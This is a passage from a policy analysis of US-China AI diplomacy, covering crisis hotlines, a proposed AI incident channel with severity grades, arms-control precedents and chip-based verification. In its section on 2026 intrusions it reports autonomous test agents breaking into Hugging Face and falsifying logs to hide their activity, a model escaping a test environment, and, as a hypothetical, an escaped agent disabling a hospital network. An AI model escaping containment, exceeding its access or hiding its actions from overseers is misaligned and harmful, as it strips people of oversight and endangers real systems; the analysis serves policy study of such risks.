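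A hotline also needs rules for when to use it. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union added an agreement on accidents, in which each promised to report at once any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon and to give notice of missile launches towards the other's territory. Ruhl wants an AI counterpart that would also cover major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. Training runs would be hard to include because companies keep their plans for them secret, whereas the other side could see a missile launch on radar anyway.

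The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships followed each other closely and sometimes collided, and crews aimed guns at each other's ships. The agreement forbade simulated attacks and required captains to stay clear of the other navy's formations, signal their intentions and warn of dangerous exercises. It did not limit the size of either fleet or where it could sail. Naval attachés passed on complaints as they arose, and officers from both navies met once a year to review the past year's incidents. These meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when many other contacts stopped, and it probably helped that the participants were sailors discussing seamanship.

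Ruhl notes that America's National Security Commission on AI, an official advisory body, suggested a version of the 1972 agreement for autonomous systems. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, has cited the agreement as a model for managing China's rivalry with the United States.

### The Chinese-American lines in a crisis

The United States and China set up a hotline between their capitals in 1998. That January they also signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), which provides for regular meetings like those under the 1972 agreement but contains no rules for captains or pilots. The two militaries promised only to talk about safety, and they spent much of the meetings disagreeing about whether American ships and aircraft should be near China's coast at all. The Defense Telephone Link between the two defence ministries followed in 2008. Karson and Koh write in *A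 U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that a caller has to give 48 hours' notice, which rules the link out for most emergencies.

In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States said the bombing was an accident. Karson and Koh write that China did not answer the American call on the hotline. China also did not answer the hotline in April 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan without permission. China held the crew of 24 for eleven days while diplomats argued over an apology. The MMCA, then three years old, did little to help.

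Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. In response, China cancelled several sets of military talks, including the MMCA meetings, and suspended talks on law enforcement and climate change. It never formally closed the telephone link, though Karson and Koh think the line was effectively unusable. The military talks resumed only after Biden and Xi met at Woodside, fifteen months after Pelosi's visit.

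In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his counterpart over the telephone link, but the Chinese military did not connect the call, as Kimmel recalls. China's defence ministry later said the shoot-down had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. A hotline is not much use in an emergency if one side will talk only when it thinks the atmosphere is right. CNAS's *U.S. and China Can Show World Leadership by Safeguarding Military AI* (2023) argued within weeks that if a 200-year-old technology could cause this much trouble, the two countries needed confidence-building measures for AI.

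The telephone link reportedly worked on at least one tense occasion. In the autumn of 2020, American officials learned that the Chinese army seriously feared a surprise attack. Ruhl cites reports that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Mark Milley, assured his counterpart that he would call before any American attack. But this conversation did not follow a fatal incident, and there was time to arrange it. Ruhl cautions that governments keep most crisis calls secret, so the lines may have been more useful than the public record suggests.

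### Why Beijing answered less often than Moscow

Ruhl credits the Cuban Missile Crisis with giving Washington and Moscow a shared habit of crisis communication. Leaders in both capitals knew they had come close to nuclear war. The United States and China have had dangerous moments, but none that frightened both governments as badly.

The Cold War agreements also protected both sides about equally. American and Soviet warships met all over the world, so a rule against aiming guns helped both navies. But American ships and aircraft operate near China far more often than Chinese ones operate near the United States. Chinese officials and strategists therefore argue that safety arrangements make it safer for the Americans to do things that China wants them to stop doing. They often compare this to giving a seat belt to a speeding driver. China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, made a similar point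 in Singapore in June 2023, when he said that the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away.

The argument has some merit, because a pilot whose government can explain away a collision may well fly closer. But refusing to talk has not ended the flights. The Americans resumed them within weeks of the Hainan collision, and Beijing's silence in the meantime left both governments less well informed.

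China probably also has less principled reasons for not answering. A Chinese officer who takes an American call needs political approval for what he says, and in the first hours of a crisis the leadership may not have decided anything. Leaving a call unanswered is also an easy way to show anger.

The seat belt comparison carries over only partly to AI. An agent can reach a network in either country without any ship going there, and China has had its own case with Moonshot's Kimi K3, which got around a British test environment. China might also learn more from the warnings than the United States would, because American models are stronger. A Chinese official could still object that the channel lets American laboratories run reckless tests and apologise by telephone afterwards.

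Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy think the best safeguard against either government withholding the channel as a bargaining chip is for both to see roughly the same risk. They cite China's 2025 national emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, as a sign of Chinese concern.

### The intrusions of 2026

Incidents in 2026 gave the two governments real cases to plan around. In July, autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a safety exercise. Reuters, cited by VOA, reported that nearly 700 agents took part and falsified logs to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data.

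OpenAI did not know at first what its agents had done. According to its technical report of August 2026, the attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. Even with a good hotline, the company could not have told any government that its agents had caused the attack until a week after it ended.

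The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), because more restricted American models had proved less useful. Xiao goes further, crediting the Chinese model with helping to contain the agents, and takes the episode as an argument for cooperation. Chinese regulators reacted more defensively. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, called for particular vigilance against frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems.

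### What an AI channel would need

The most developed plan for a standing arrangement comes from Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They take the MMCA as their model, since it shows that the two countries can keep up talks that are regular, narrow and useful to both. Their dialogue would have four functions:

- develop shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
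- exchange information routinely on risks, incidents and domestic rules
- set procedures for notifying each other of incidents
- consult after an incident and review what happened

A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. The reviews would resemble the yearly meetings under the 1972 agreement. The routine exchanges would keep the line in use between emergencies, which is also why Karson and Koh want regular non-emergency contact.

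The MMCA is an awkward model in one respect, because China cancelled its meetings, along with others, in 2022. Karson and Koh would reduce the risk of cancellation by placing the AI channel in civilian agencies, which they think are less exposed to political shocks than the armed forces. Godek and Elmgren would also adapt existing military channels to handle accidents involving military AI in the physical world. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University wants a dedicated military hotline because automated cyber exchanges might escalate too fast for people to step in, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

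Even opponents of a broader agreement can support an incident line. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* opposes any enforceable limit on American AI but still favours crisis channels. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that the two governments establish a way to define urgent safety concerns, which an incident line would also need.

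Governments can share only the incidents they know about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. China's cybersecurity rules give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious incident, but this duty falls on the victim, not the developer. Under China's May 2026 policy on AI agents, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. A 2025 California law gives frontier developers fifteen days to report a critical incident, which is too slow for a hotline, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

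Karson and Koh consider reporting systems underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start building the channel now because waiting for those systems to mature could take too long. The companies' absence from the talks may be a larger problem. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* lists it among the reasons to doubt that anyone would use the alert system effectively.

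An AI incident channel needs a threshold for what to report. The American proposal of 20 September covered incidents that threaten national security, a term that can mean nearly anything, and left chip controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Karson and Koh define an incident more narrowly, as an event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, is misused or falls under someone else's control, and which endangers life or property so badly that it needs an urgent, large-scale response. The breach in Australia might well fall short of that. Triolo would set a lower threshold and suggests unauthorised access by an autonomous agent as a likely trigger. A low threshold produces many trivial calls, but if it is too high, the other government may never learn of near misses.

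Grading incidents would ease this problem, and Chinese experts have suggested something similar for AI risks. In a reply to Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sun Chenghao proposes ranking military AI risks by urgency and potential harm, and sorting them by whether a government, a non-state actor or a technical flaw set them off. He admits that today's ratings rest largely on subjective judgement. Beijing Review (2026), a Chinese state magazine, also suggests joint work on risk classification. Sun doesn't want grades to replace red lines, since he calls for both. For an incident channel, though, grades are more practical. Telling a government that it has crossed a red line sounds like an accusation, whereas a grade just tells the duty officer how fast to act. A scale might look like this:

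| Level | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent escapes a test but reaches no foreign system | Discuss at the next regular meeting |
| 2 | An agent enters a computer in the other country without serious damage | Notify within a day |
| 3 | An agent disables a hospital or power grid in the other country | Call at once and connect the engineers |
| 4 | An AI system interferes with nuclear command | Call at once and inform both leaders |

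The scale is only an illustration, but its top level reflects the view of Melanie Sisson of Brookings, who told VOA that news of such an incident should quickly reach the two leaders.

The Asia Society analysis lists nine American agencies or offices with something to contribute on frontier AI, from the National Security Agency to the Treasury, but finds that none is clearly in charge of it. Karson and Koh suggest the State Department as the American office for the channel, since it already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, a notification channel with Moscow. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has testing agreements with the major American laboratories, would supply the expertise. For China, they suggest the Foreign Ministry with the Cyberspace Administration, or the Cyberspace Administration in the lead, so that a warning reaches engineers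 without first going up the political chain. Xiao proposes a more modest start, with designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies.

Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how it protects sensitive information. Karson and Koh would limit it to technical facts and exclude intelligence sharing and arguments about blame. A useful message would give the time of the incident, the systems affected and the steps needed to contain the damage, but leave out the model's parameters and any description of the break-in that others could copy. Companies would probably also want a promise that neither government will use a warning as grounds for sanctions.

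In the first hours of an incident, the receiving office should confirm at once that it has received a message, even if it knows nothing more yet, and both sides should preserve their records. They also need to know that the caller is real, because a forged warning could be worse than none. Colin Kahl, in the same exchange with Sisson, proposes agreed ways to verify text and voice messages, and a pledge that neither government will use AI to fake communications.

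### An agent in a hospital network

Suppose an autonomous agent being tested by an American company escapes into the network of a hospital in Chengdu. Doctors lose access to patient records, and ambulances have to go elsewhere. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave VOA a similar example, an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital, as the kind of case the American and Chinese governments would probably focus on.

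The company may not know what its agent has done, just as OpenAI didn't know in July. So the first call would probably come from the victim's side. If the hospital counts as critical infrastructure, it reports to the Chinese authorities within an hour. They see that the traffic comes from an American data centre and that patients are in danger, which makes the incident level 3, and they call the American office. They give the time, the services affected and the addresses of the computers involved, and ask for help in stopping the traffic without accusing anyone.

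The American office confirms the message, and CAISI starts calling the cloud provider and the companies it works with. With luck, one of them finds the agent within hours, shuts it down and saves its logs. Washington then tells Beijing when the agent stopped, whether any copies are still running and what the hospital should block. A few weeks later, engineers from both countries review the case, including why the company didn't notice.

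With less luck, the search takes a week, and on the first day Washington can say only that it did not order the attack. Beijing has little reason to believe this. Karson and Koh would send clearly hostile acts by states to other channels, but at that point nobody can be sure whether the attack is one. An intelligence service that had broken into the hospital could use the accident line as cover.

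The Americans' next actions are better evidence than their statements. In 1967, Soviet ships shadowing the American fleet could watch where the carrier aircraft went. Chinese engineers could likewise check whether the traffic stopped when Washington said it would, and compare the agent's logs with the hospital's own records. These checks would give Chinese leaders a reason to wait before retaliating, although they would not prove that the intrusion was an accident.

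The procedure would be harder to follow if the agent ran on a Chinese open-weight model and the hospital were in Ohio. Anyone could have downloaded the model and run it on a rented computer in a third country. The Chinese developer would have no logs and no way to shut the agent down. A duty to report would not help, because the developer would know no more about the attack than the hospital did.

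## Arms treaties and scientists' conferences compared with the AI talks

An incident channel helps governments after something has gone wrong, whereas an arms treaty limits the weapons themselves. None of the AI talks with China has produced such a limit. Four earlier cases suggest what reaching one might take: the Pugwash conferences of scientists, the American-Soviet missile treaties, the ban on biological weapons, and the 2015 American-Chinese pledge on cyber theft.

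### Pugwash and the treaties of 1963 and 1972

In 1955 eleven scientists and philosophers, including Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell, signed a public warning about nuclear war. Two years later 22 scientists and scholars from East and West met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting, and the conferences have continued under the Pugwash name. The Chinese physicist Zhou Peiyuan attended the first one, but Chinese scientists stayed away from the early 1960s until the 1980s, so they missed the years when the conferences probably had the most influence.

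In the early 1960s Washington and Moscow both wanted to stop nuclear tests but could not agree on how to catch cheating. An underground explosion can look like a small earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites, but the Soviet government feared spies. In 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference suggested sealed, automatic seismic stations. That December Nikita Khrushchev offered to accept three stations and two or three inspections a year, but President Kennedy wanted more inspections. The two governments then left underground tests out of the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which bans explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could detect the other's tests from a distance.

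Admirers and enemies both credit Pugwash with a great deal. The Nobel Prize's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* mentions "useful background roles" in half a dozen treaties, though another page on the same site reports only what "many claim". Eagle Forum's *Perpetuating Pugwash Brainwash*, a column from a conservative American group, complains that Walt Rostow called for a test ban at a Pugwash meeting in Moscow and then pursued it inside the Kennedy administration. The column is hostile, but it shows that such meetings can matter because some participants later hold office. Rubinson's *Pugwash literature review* (2019) explains that historians have trouble proving more, partly because the conferences were private and the organisation was complicated.

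The evidence is fuller for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited each country to two sites, later one, for shooting down incoming missiles. American scientists had concluded that such defences would make both countries less safe. Each would build more missiles to get through the other's defences, and in a crisis each would have a reason to strike first, because its defences could cope better with a weakened retaliation than with a full attack.

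*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study that relies mainly on the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, traces how this argument reached Moscow. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after informal meetings with Americans. Several Soviet participants had connections to the country's leaders, who came to use similar arguments. The case study finds strong evidence that the scientists changed one another's minds, but only weak evidence that they changed the government's. Soviet leaders may have hoped that missile defence would work until the scientists persuaded them that it was dangerous, or they may already have given up on the technology and wanted an easy agreement. The case study rates these explanations about equally likely.

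The Soviet participants had little independence. Their government watched them and hoped to use the conferences for propaganda, and according to Evangelista, one of them worked for the KGB. The argument about missile defence still reached Soviet officials, perhaps partly because they were paying attention. This weakens the objection that talking to Chinese experts is pointless because they answer to Beijing.

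The case study also stresses frequent contact, access to leaders, and a time when those leaders already want an agreement. The careers of Xue Lan and Fu Ying show that Chinese participants in the AI dialogues have access to leaders. Contact is less frequent, since the scientists' dialogues (IDAIS) have met only every five to ten months.

### Counting missiles under INF and START

The treaties with the strictest checks dealt with objects that inspectors could find, measure and count. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Each government told the other where its missiles were, and inspectors visited the bases, watched the destruction and could return at short notice.

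A Soviet factory at Votkinsk posed a special problem because it still made a long-range missile that the INF Treaty allowed, part of which closely resembled part of a banned missile. For 13 years, American inspectors therefore kept watch at the factory gates, where they could measure and X-ray what came out. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 studies, reports Hickey's conclusion from this case that an AI agreement would also need ways to tell permitted systems from restricted ones.

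That would be much harder with AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that trained experts can check physical measurements against objective standards, while no comparable method can show in advance what harm an AI system might do.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 and its successor, New START, limited long-range nuclear weapons. New START allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also required regular exchanges of data and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The negotiators agreed to count each bomber as one warhead, although it could carry many more. This made the total inaccurate but easy to check, and both governments preferred it to a more accurate figure they would have had to argue about.

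Governments already use a similar shortcut for AI. Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that they often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained, so several have based rules on the amount of compute used to train it. Training compute can be expressed as a number, but it is only a rough guide to danger, as the bomber rule was to the number of warheads.

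These treaties ended despite their inspections. The United States accused Russia of building a banned missile and left the INF Treaty in 2019, partly because China had never joined and had many missiles of the same type. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Some critics think arms control never achieved much. A collection from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, includes an essay on the "exaggerated history" of arms control and another arguing that it must fail.

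### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but provides no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat until Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible.

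In the 1990s governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. AI companies would probably raise the same objection. The technical difficulty is similar too, because much of the same laboratory equipment can be used for a vaccine or a weapon, just as a model that finds software flaws can help repair or exploit them.

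The 1993 chemical weapons treaty is more encouraging, because its inspectors routinely visit commercial plants that make civilian chemicals, and have made hundreds of these visits in China. Belfield cites their work as a model of rigour. However, governments have never used the treaty's strongest tool, the surprise "challenge inspection", according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The inspectors also look for particular chemicals in particular quantities, and an AI inspector would have no such list.

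### The 2015 pledge against commercial cyber theft

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2015, he and President Obama promised that neither government would conduct or "knowingly support" cyber theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying on governments. The United States had pressured China beforehand by charging five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014 and threatening sanctions shortly before the visit.

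Whether China kept its pledge is still in dispute. In 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The criminal charges and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces may explain as much of the decline as the pledge does. China's hackers may also have become harder to detect as civilian intelligence took over from less careful military units. By late 2018 American officials were openly accusing China of breaking the pledge. Beijing denied it and said China was itself a victim of hacking.

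Kimmel calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable, and blames its wording. It covered only theft that a government intended to benefit its companies, and neither country trusts the other to judge intent. An American investigator might be able to show that a hacker in Shanghai copied the design of a turbine, but it would be harder to prove that his superiors meant it for a manufacturer and not for the navy.

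The same difficulty would affect a promise about AI that depends on what officials knew or intended. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI has a similar problem, because an outsider cannot see whether a human was "involved" in a decision.

### China's own record

China has refused some arms limits and accepted others. In 1963 it denounced the test ban as a fraud. The complaint had some basis, because Kennedy had hoped the treaty would hinder China's nuclear programme. China exploded its first atomic bomb in 1964. It also stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which allows only five countries to have nuclear weapons, and called it discriminatory. China joined in 1992 as one of the five, so it did not have to give up its nuclear weapons.

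China gave up more under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. In 1995 the head of the Norwegian Nobel Committee condemned China and France for continuing to test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Nuclear Scientists Win Nobel for Peace* (1995). China carried out its last declared test in July 1996 and signed the treaty that September. By then it had carried out 45 tests, and the United States more than 1,000. Neither country has ratified the treaty. Still, China agreed to stop with much less test data than the United States, which is the best evidence that it can accept a limit while it is behind.

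During those years the American nuclear weapons laboratories also worked with their Chinese counterparts on guarding and tracking nuclear material, and held a joint demonstration in Beijing in 1998. A congressional committee under Christopher Cox then accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the exchanges ended. Ding, another scholar in Hatz's review, studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with Russia and China. He found that complex technologies require closer cooperation and more trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. AI safety research probably has the same problem, as Guest and Williams feared.

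Beijing has mostly refused to negotiate over the number of its warheads. It usually argues that the United States and Russia should first reduce their much larger arsenals. *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands* (Feng, 2026) puts China's stockpile at around 620 warheads, while the United States had about 3,700 in 2023. Kimmel thinks China is racing for parity because it does not want to negotiate while it is behind, and he sees this as a closer parallel to the AI race than the arms-control treaties are.

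Washington and Beijing held one round of arms-control consultations, on 6 November 2023. The following January a White House official was still urging Beijing to respond to American ideas for reducing risk, according to *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US*. On 17 July 2024 a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said China would hold off on another round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan (Liang, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, 2024). He added that the responsibility lay entirely with Washington (DW, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024).

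The arms sales were a real grievance, but Beijing had shown little interest in a second round of talks even before it announced the suspension. Four months later, Xi nevertheless accepted the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. He was evidently willing to agree on a principle while avoiding talks that might have exposed China's forces.

In October 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing for the United States and China to visit each other's nuclear sites. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared in Shenzhen that they would "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", according to The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*. They did not promise to negotiate limits or set a date for the talks. Trump told Reuters the same day that cuts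 were "a very hard thing".

Feng argued before the meeting that Beijing is skilled at talking for the sake of talking, and wins concessions by offering dialogue and threatening to leave it. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* cites some contrary evidence. China warned the United States and other countries before missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, although no agreement with Washington required this. Both views may be right, since China seems willing to take small steps that it can control but much less willing to let others check them.

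### How frontier AI compares

| | Missiles under INF and START | Biological weapons | Commercial cyber theft | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, one by one | No, a small sample can grow into a large stock | No, victims may never notice | Chips and data centres partly, copies of models no |
| Who owns it? | Governments | Governments, though companies own similar equipment | Government agencies and their contractors | Mostly private companies |
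| How fast does it change? | Over years or decades | Over years | Within weeks or months | Within months |
| Civilian use | Very little | Medicine and farming | Security testing with similar tools | Most of its use |
| Parity between the sides | Roughly equal forces | Unclear, because programmes were secret | Unequal, with more American secrets to steal | American lead, especially in compute |
| Shared crisis | Cuba, 1962 | None | None | The intrusions of 2026, with much less fear |

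AI differs from missiles on every row of the table and is more like biology. That is discouraging, because governments agreed to ban biological weapons but never found a way to enforce the ban. But chips and data centres are large physical objects, and people who want AI inspections mostly start with them.

The speed of change would also affect an agreement after governments had signed it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their models, but their data centres keep growing, doubling their compute every six months. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. After two years, it would need less than six months because it would have far more compute.

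The leader needs enough time to discover the cheating and respond. In Gan's example, the time left becomes too short after about 19 months, when monitoring strict enough to deter cheating starts to cost more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months. These figures use assumed values and don't describe real countries, but the mechanism is plausible. An AI limit might need renegotiation almost every year, whereas a warhead limit that was safe in 1991 was still fairly safe in 1995.

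Gan's model also complicates a common lesson from nuclear history. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to place dangerous nuclear work under an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, think that the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to lock in the American lead, and that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. By that reasoning, China will become more willing to accept AI limits as it catches up.

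Gan argues that the limits become harder to maintain as the follower catches up. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Greater equality could therefore make Beijing more interested in signing, but also make both governments more worried about cheating.

The last row of the table could change quickly. The Center for American Progress wants American officials to brief their Chinese counterparts on the break-in at Hugging Face and take their questions. It quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who calls the attack "by far the most visceral evidence we have so far" of what losing control might look like. It also suggests that the Chinese Communist Party has its own reason to care, since a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its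 rule. But the break-in involved two American companies and gave neither government reason to fear that war was about to begin.

### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* gives three reasons to drop the comparison. First, AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear fission matters politically mainly because of weapons. Second, nuclear programmes need plutonium or enriched uranium, which a few governments can withhold. AI has no equivalent, because smugglers move chips, rivals learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Third, even one old nuclear bomb changes a country's position in the world, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. The article recommends building on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common safety standards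 for a widely used technology.

Belfield disagrees about the inputs. He writes that the sensitive nuclear goods on international control lists have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making advanced chips have only one to three. Training a frontier model also takes huge, visible data centres, so a regulator could focus on five to ten companies. He admits that his case weakens if better algorithms make it unnecessary to gather so many chips in one place. Chip controls may slow the training of new models, but they do little about open-weight models people have already downloaded.

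Historians add that the line between peaceful and dangerous nuclear work was never as obvious as it looks now. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* attributes it to long political and technical negotiations, in which governments adopted the tools they could agree on, not necessarily the most reliable ones. This is a good answer to the claim that AI is too general to regulate. Negotiators would have to invent a dividing line for AI too, and the bomber rule suggests that the line could be useful even if it were inaccurate.

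Nuclear history also shows that governments can reach an agreement without sharing the same aims. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements served several purposes at once. Some supporters of the 1972 missile-defence treaty wanted disarmament, others wanted a more stable balance, and others wanted an advantage over the other side. Similarly, an AI agreement might suit both governments for a time even if Bessent wants to protect an American lead and Beijing wants relief from chip controls.

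On balance, the critics are right that nuclear institutions would be hard to copy for AI, especially a system that depends on withholding a scarce material. The comparison is more useful for understanding the politics, above all the order in which governments acted.

### From experts to declarations to limits

The test ban shows that order most clearly. Pugwash began in 1957. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva at their governments' request to work out which nuclear tests they could detect. Later that year the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated, relying on public declarations. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, but in 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned only the tests they could detect.

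Governments that tried to skip the early steps usually failed. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), President Eisenhower proposed in July 1955 that American and Soviet aircraft fly over each other's territory to check for preparations for war, and Moscow rejected the idea two weeks later. The Baruch Plan, which also required a great deal at the start, failed too. But the steps don't always follow in order. Most expert meetings never lead to a treaty, and the famous ones stand out because something followed. Governments banned biological weapons without settling how to detect them, and the 2015 cyber pledge never went beyond a declaration.

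| AI channel | Furthest stage by late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Think-tank dialogues | Experts | Comparison of terms, proposals on nuclear command and non-state actors |
| IDAIS | Experts | Proposed red lines that bind nobody |
| AI summits | Declarations | Bletchley and New Delhi declarations |
| Geneva talks and Lima statement | Declaration | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons |
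| United Nations and China's own proposals | Declarations and new institutions | General Assembly resolutions, a scientific panel, the World AI Cooperation Organization |
| US-China talks of 2026 | Declaration | A dialogue, an unfinished incident channel, an unwritten understanding on military AI |

None of these channels has reached the stage of setting limits. The companies' voluntary Seoul commitments come closest. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI barely counts as a declaration, because only the American side has described it.

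The declarations on AI also came quickly. Governments signed the Bletchley Declaration the day after the scientists published their first joint statement, so they could hardly have learned much from it. The AI talks have not yet had an equivalent of the 1958 Geneva meeting, where scientists worked for their governments on a narrow technical question and reported what they could and could not detect. IDAIS brings scientists together but has no official mandate, and the international scientific reports survey the whole field but do not explain how two governments could check on each other. Bessent's plan to compare methods of testing models could lead to such a meeting if both countries sent people who run the tests.

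## What could be verified and what could not

Whether an AI agreement could be verified depends on what governments promise. A limit on large training runs would involve things inspectors can measure, because such runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. A promise to keep humans in charge of weapons would be harder to verify, because foreign inspectors are unlikely to see inside a country's command system.

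| Possible commitment | What the other government would need to know | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on large training runs | How many chips exist, where they are and what they are doing | Registers, inspections, power readings, monitoring devices | The same ability needs fewer chips each year |
| Safety tests before release | Whether the developer tested the model it released, and whether the test was any good | Repeat tests under secure conditions | Tests miss some dangers |
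| Restrictions on research | Whether anyone is working on forbidden methods | Whistleblowers, interviews, auditors | Many experiments need only a few chips |
| Human control of weapons | How a command system would work in a crisis | Doctrine, exercises, staffing | There is nothing to measure |

So far Washington and Beijing have jointly made only the last of these promises, for nuclear weapons in 2024 and, less clearly, for military operations in 2026. The other three are mostly proposals by researchers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed plans for international AI agreements and notes that many measures recur. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is one of the longest catalogues of verification methods. Both researchers wrote it at MIRI, an institute that campaigns on extreme AI risk, so they would like verification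 to be possible.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mostly by researchers at the think tank RAND, breaks the task into four questions:

- Did the declared chips do the work their owner declared?
- Did that work comply with the rules?
- Did the declared chips also do work that the owner left out?
- Are there chips that the owner never declared?

Inspectors need a good answer to all four, because a government that wanted to cheat would concentrate on the one they handle worst.

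### Counting the chips

The simplest method starts with a register. Every owner declares how many AI chips it has and where they are, and updates the entry when it sells or moves them. Inspectors then visit the declared data centres and check a random sample of chips against their identity numbers. To make sure nobody removes chips between visits, the two governments jointly watch the gates and point cameras at the racks. American inspectors watched a Soviet missile factory in much the same way. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls START, with its detailed inspections, perhaps the closest existing treaty.

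New chips would be fairly easy to register, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. The millions already in use would be harder to register, because Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them, and smuggled chips are the least likely to appear in a new one. To help verify a chip's location, servers in known places could send it a signal and time the reply, which would show roughly the farthest away the chip could be. But the chip would have to identify itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer in its place.

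Power use and heat can help locate large undeclared sites. Satellites can photograph a data centre under construction, and infrared images may reveal a building that stays at nearly the same temperature all day because its chips run constantly. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that these papers use as a unit) draw about 130 megawatts. They cite a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts, few enough to investigate one by one.

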